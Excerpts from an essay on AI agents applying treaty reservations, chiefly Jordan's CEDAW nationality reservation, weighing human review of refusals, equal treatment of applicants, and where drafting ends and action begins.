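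The Jordanian government could fairly complain that a foreign supplier is slowing down a lawful procedure by using a clause Jordan rejected. The supplier can reply that officials remain free to refuse, and that the ministry knew the terms when it signed the contract. But the ministry could buy a different model or train its own, which would leave the girl with no protection. A supplier with little bargaining power may have to settle for less, such as a written reason in every refusal and regular checks of a sample of files.

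The official will probably reach the same result for the girl in Irbid, a few weeks later. The stricter standard mainly helps other people: the child whose stateless father the agent would have overlooked, and applicants who can appeal because they know which provision the ministry used. Those benefits are real, but a developer should not tell the public that the rule protects equal nationality rights in Jordan, since only a change in the law would do that.

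The human check could also become a formality. An official with three hundred prepared refusals to review may approve them all in one morning. The ministry could require the official to record what evidence there was about the father's nationality. This would catch the most harmful error, but it would take time and so remove some of the savings that made the ministry want an agent.

The standard might even make the inequality worse in one respect. If the agent approves the children of Jordanian fathers within minutes while the children of Jordanian mothers wait for an official, the second group faces a delay on top of the unequal law. Sending every application to an official would treat both groups alike but make everyone wait. It might be better for the agent to check the documents in every case and leave every decision to officials, at least until the ministry has enough staff to keep the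 two groups' waiting times close.

The exact line between drafting and action is also hard to draw. The defence for the CEDAW Committee is clearly drafting, and the letter to the girl is clearly action. But the ministry lawyer might next ask for a refusal letter template with a blank for the applicant's name, or for a tool that labels each file "likely ineligible" before an official sees it. The template affects nobody until someone fills it in, and then it may affect thousands. A workable test is whether the output will help decide the case of an identifiable person. By that test the label is action, because an official will tend to rely on it, but the template is drafting, which many people would find too lenient.

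Reporting every layer of law also forces the model to choose what to leave out, because a full account of Jordan's position would take several pages and the mother needs about six sentences. Those choices could favour one side. The model can reduce this risk by mentioning that there is more to say about the treaties and offering to explain. Omissions made for length differ from those that a government demands, which OpenAI has promised to disclose in its consumer products.

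The hardest problem arises when the developer applies the combined rule to other reservations. For nationality, the meaning of "stricter" is clear because fathers lose nothing when mothers gain the same right. It is less clear for the American reservation to Article 20 of the ICCPR. Suppose an agent moderates a forum for users in Ohio and must decide whether to remove a post calling for a boycott of a religious minority's shops. Removing the post limits the writer's speech, but leaving it up may expose the shopkeepers to the discrimination that Article 20 is meant to prevent. The combined rule forbids the agent to act alone on a ground the full text prohibits, but here the text protects people on both sides. The developer could send such posts to a human moderator, but the rule does not determine whether a post should stay visible while it awaits review.
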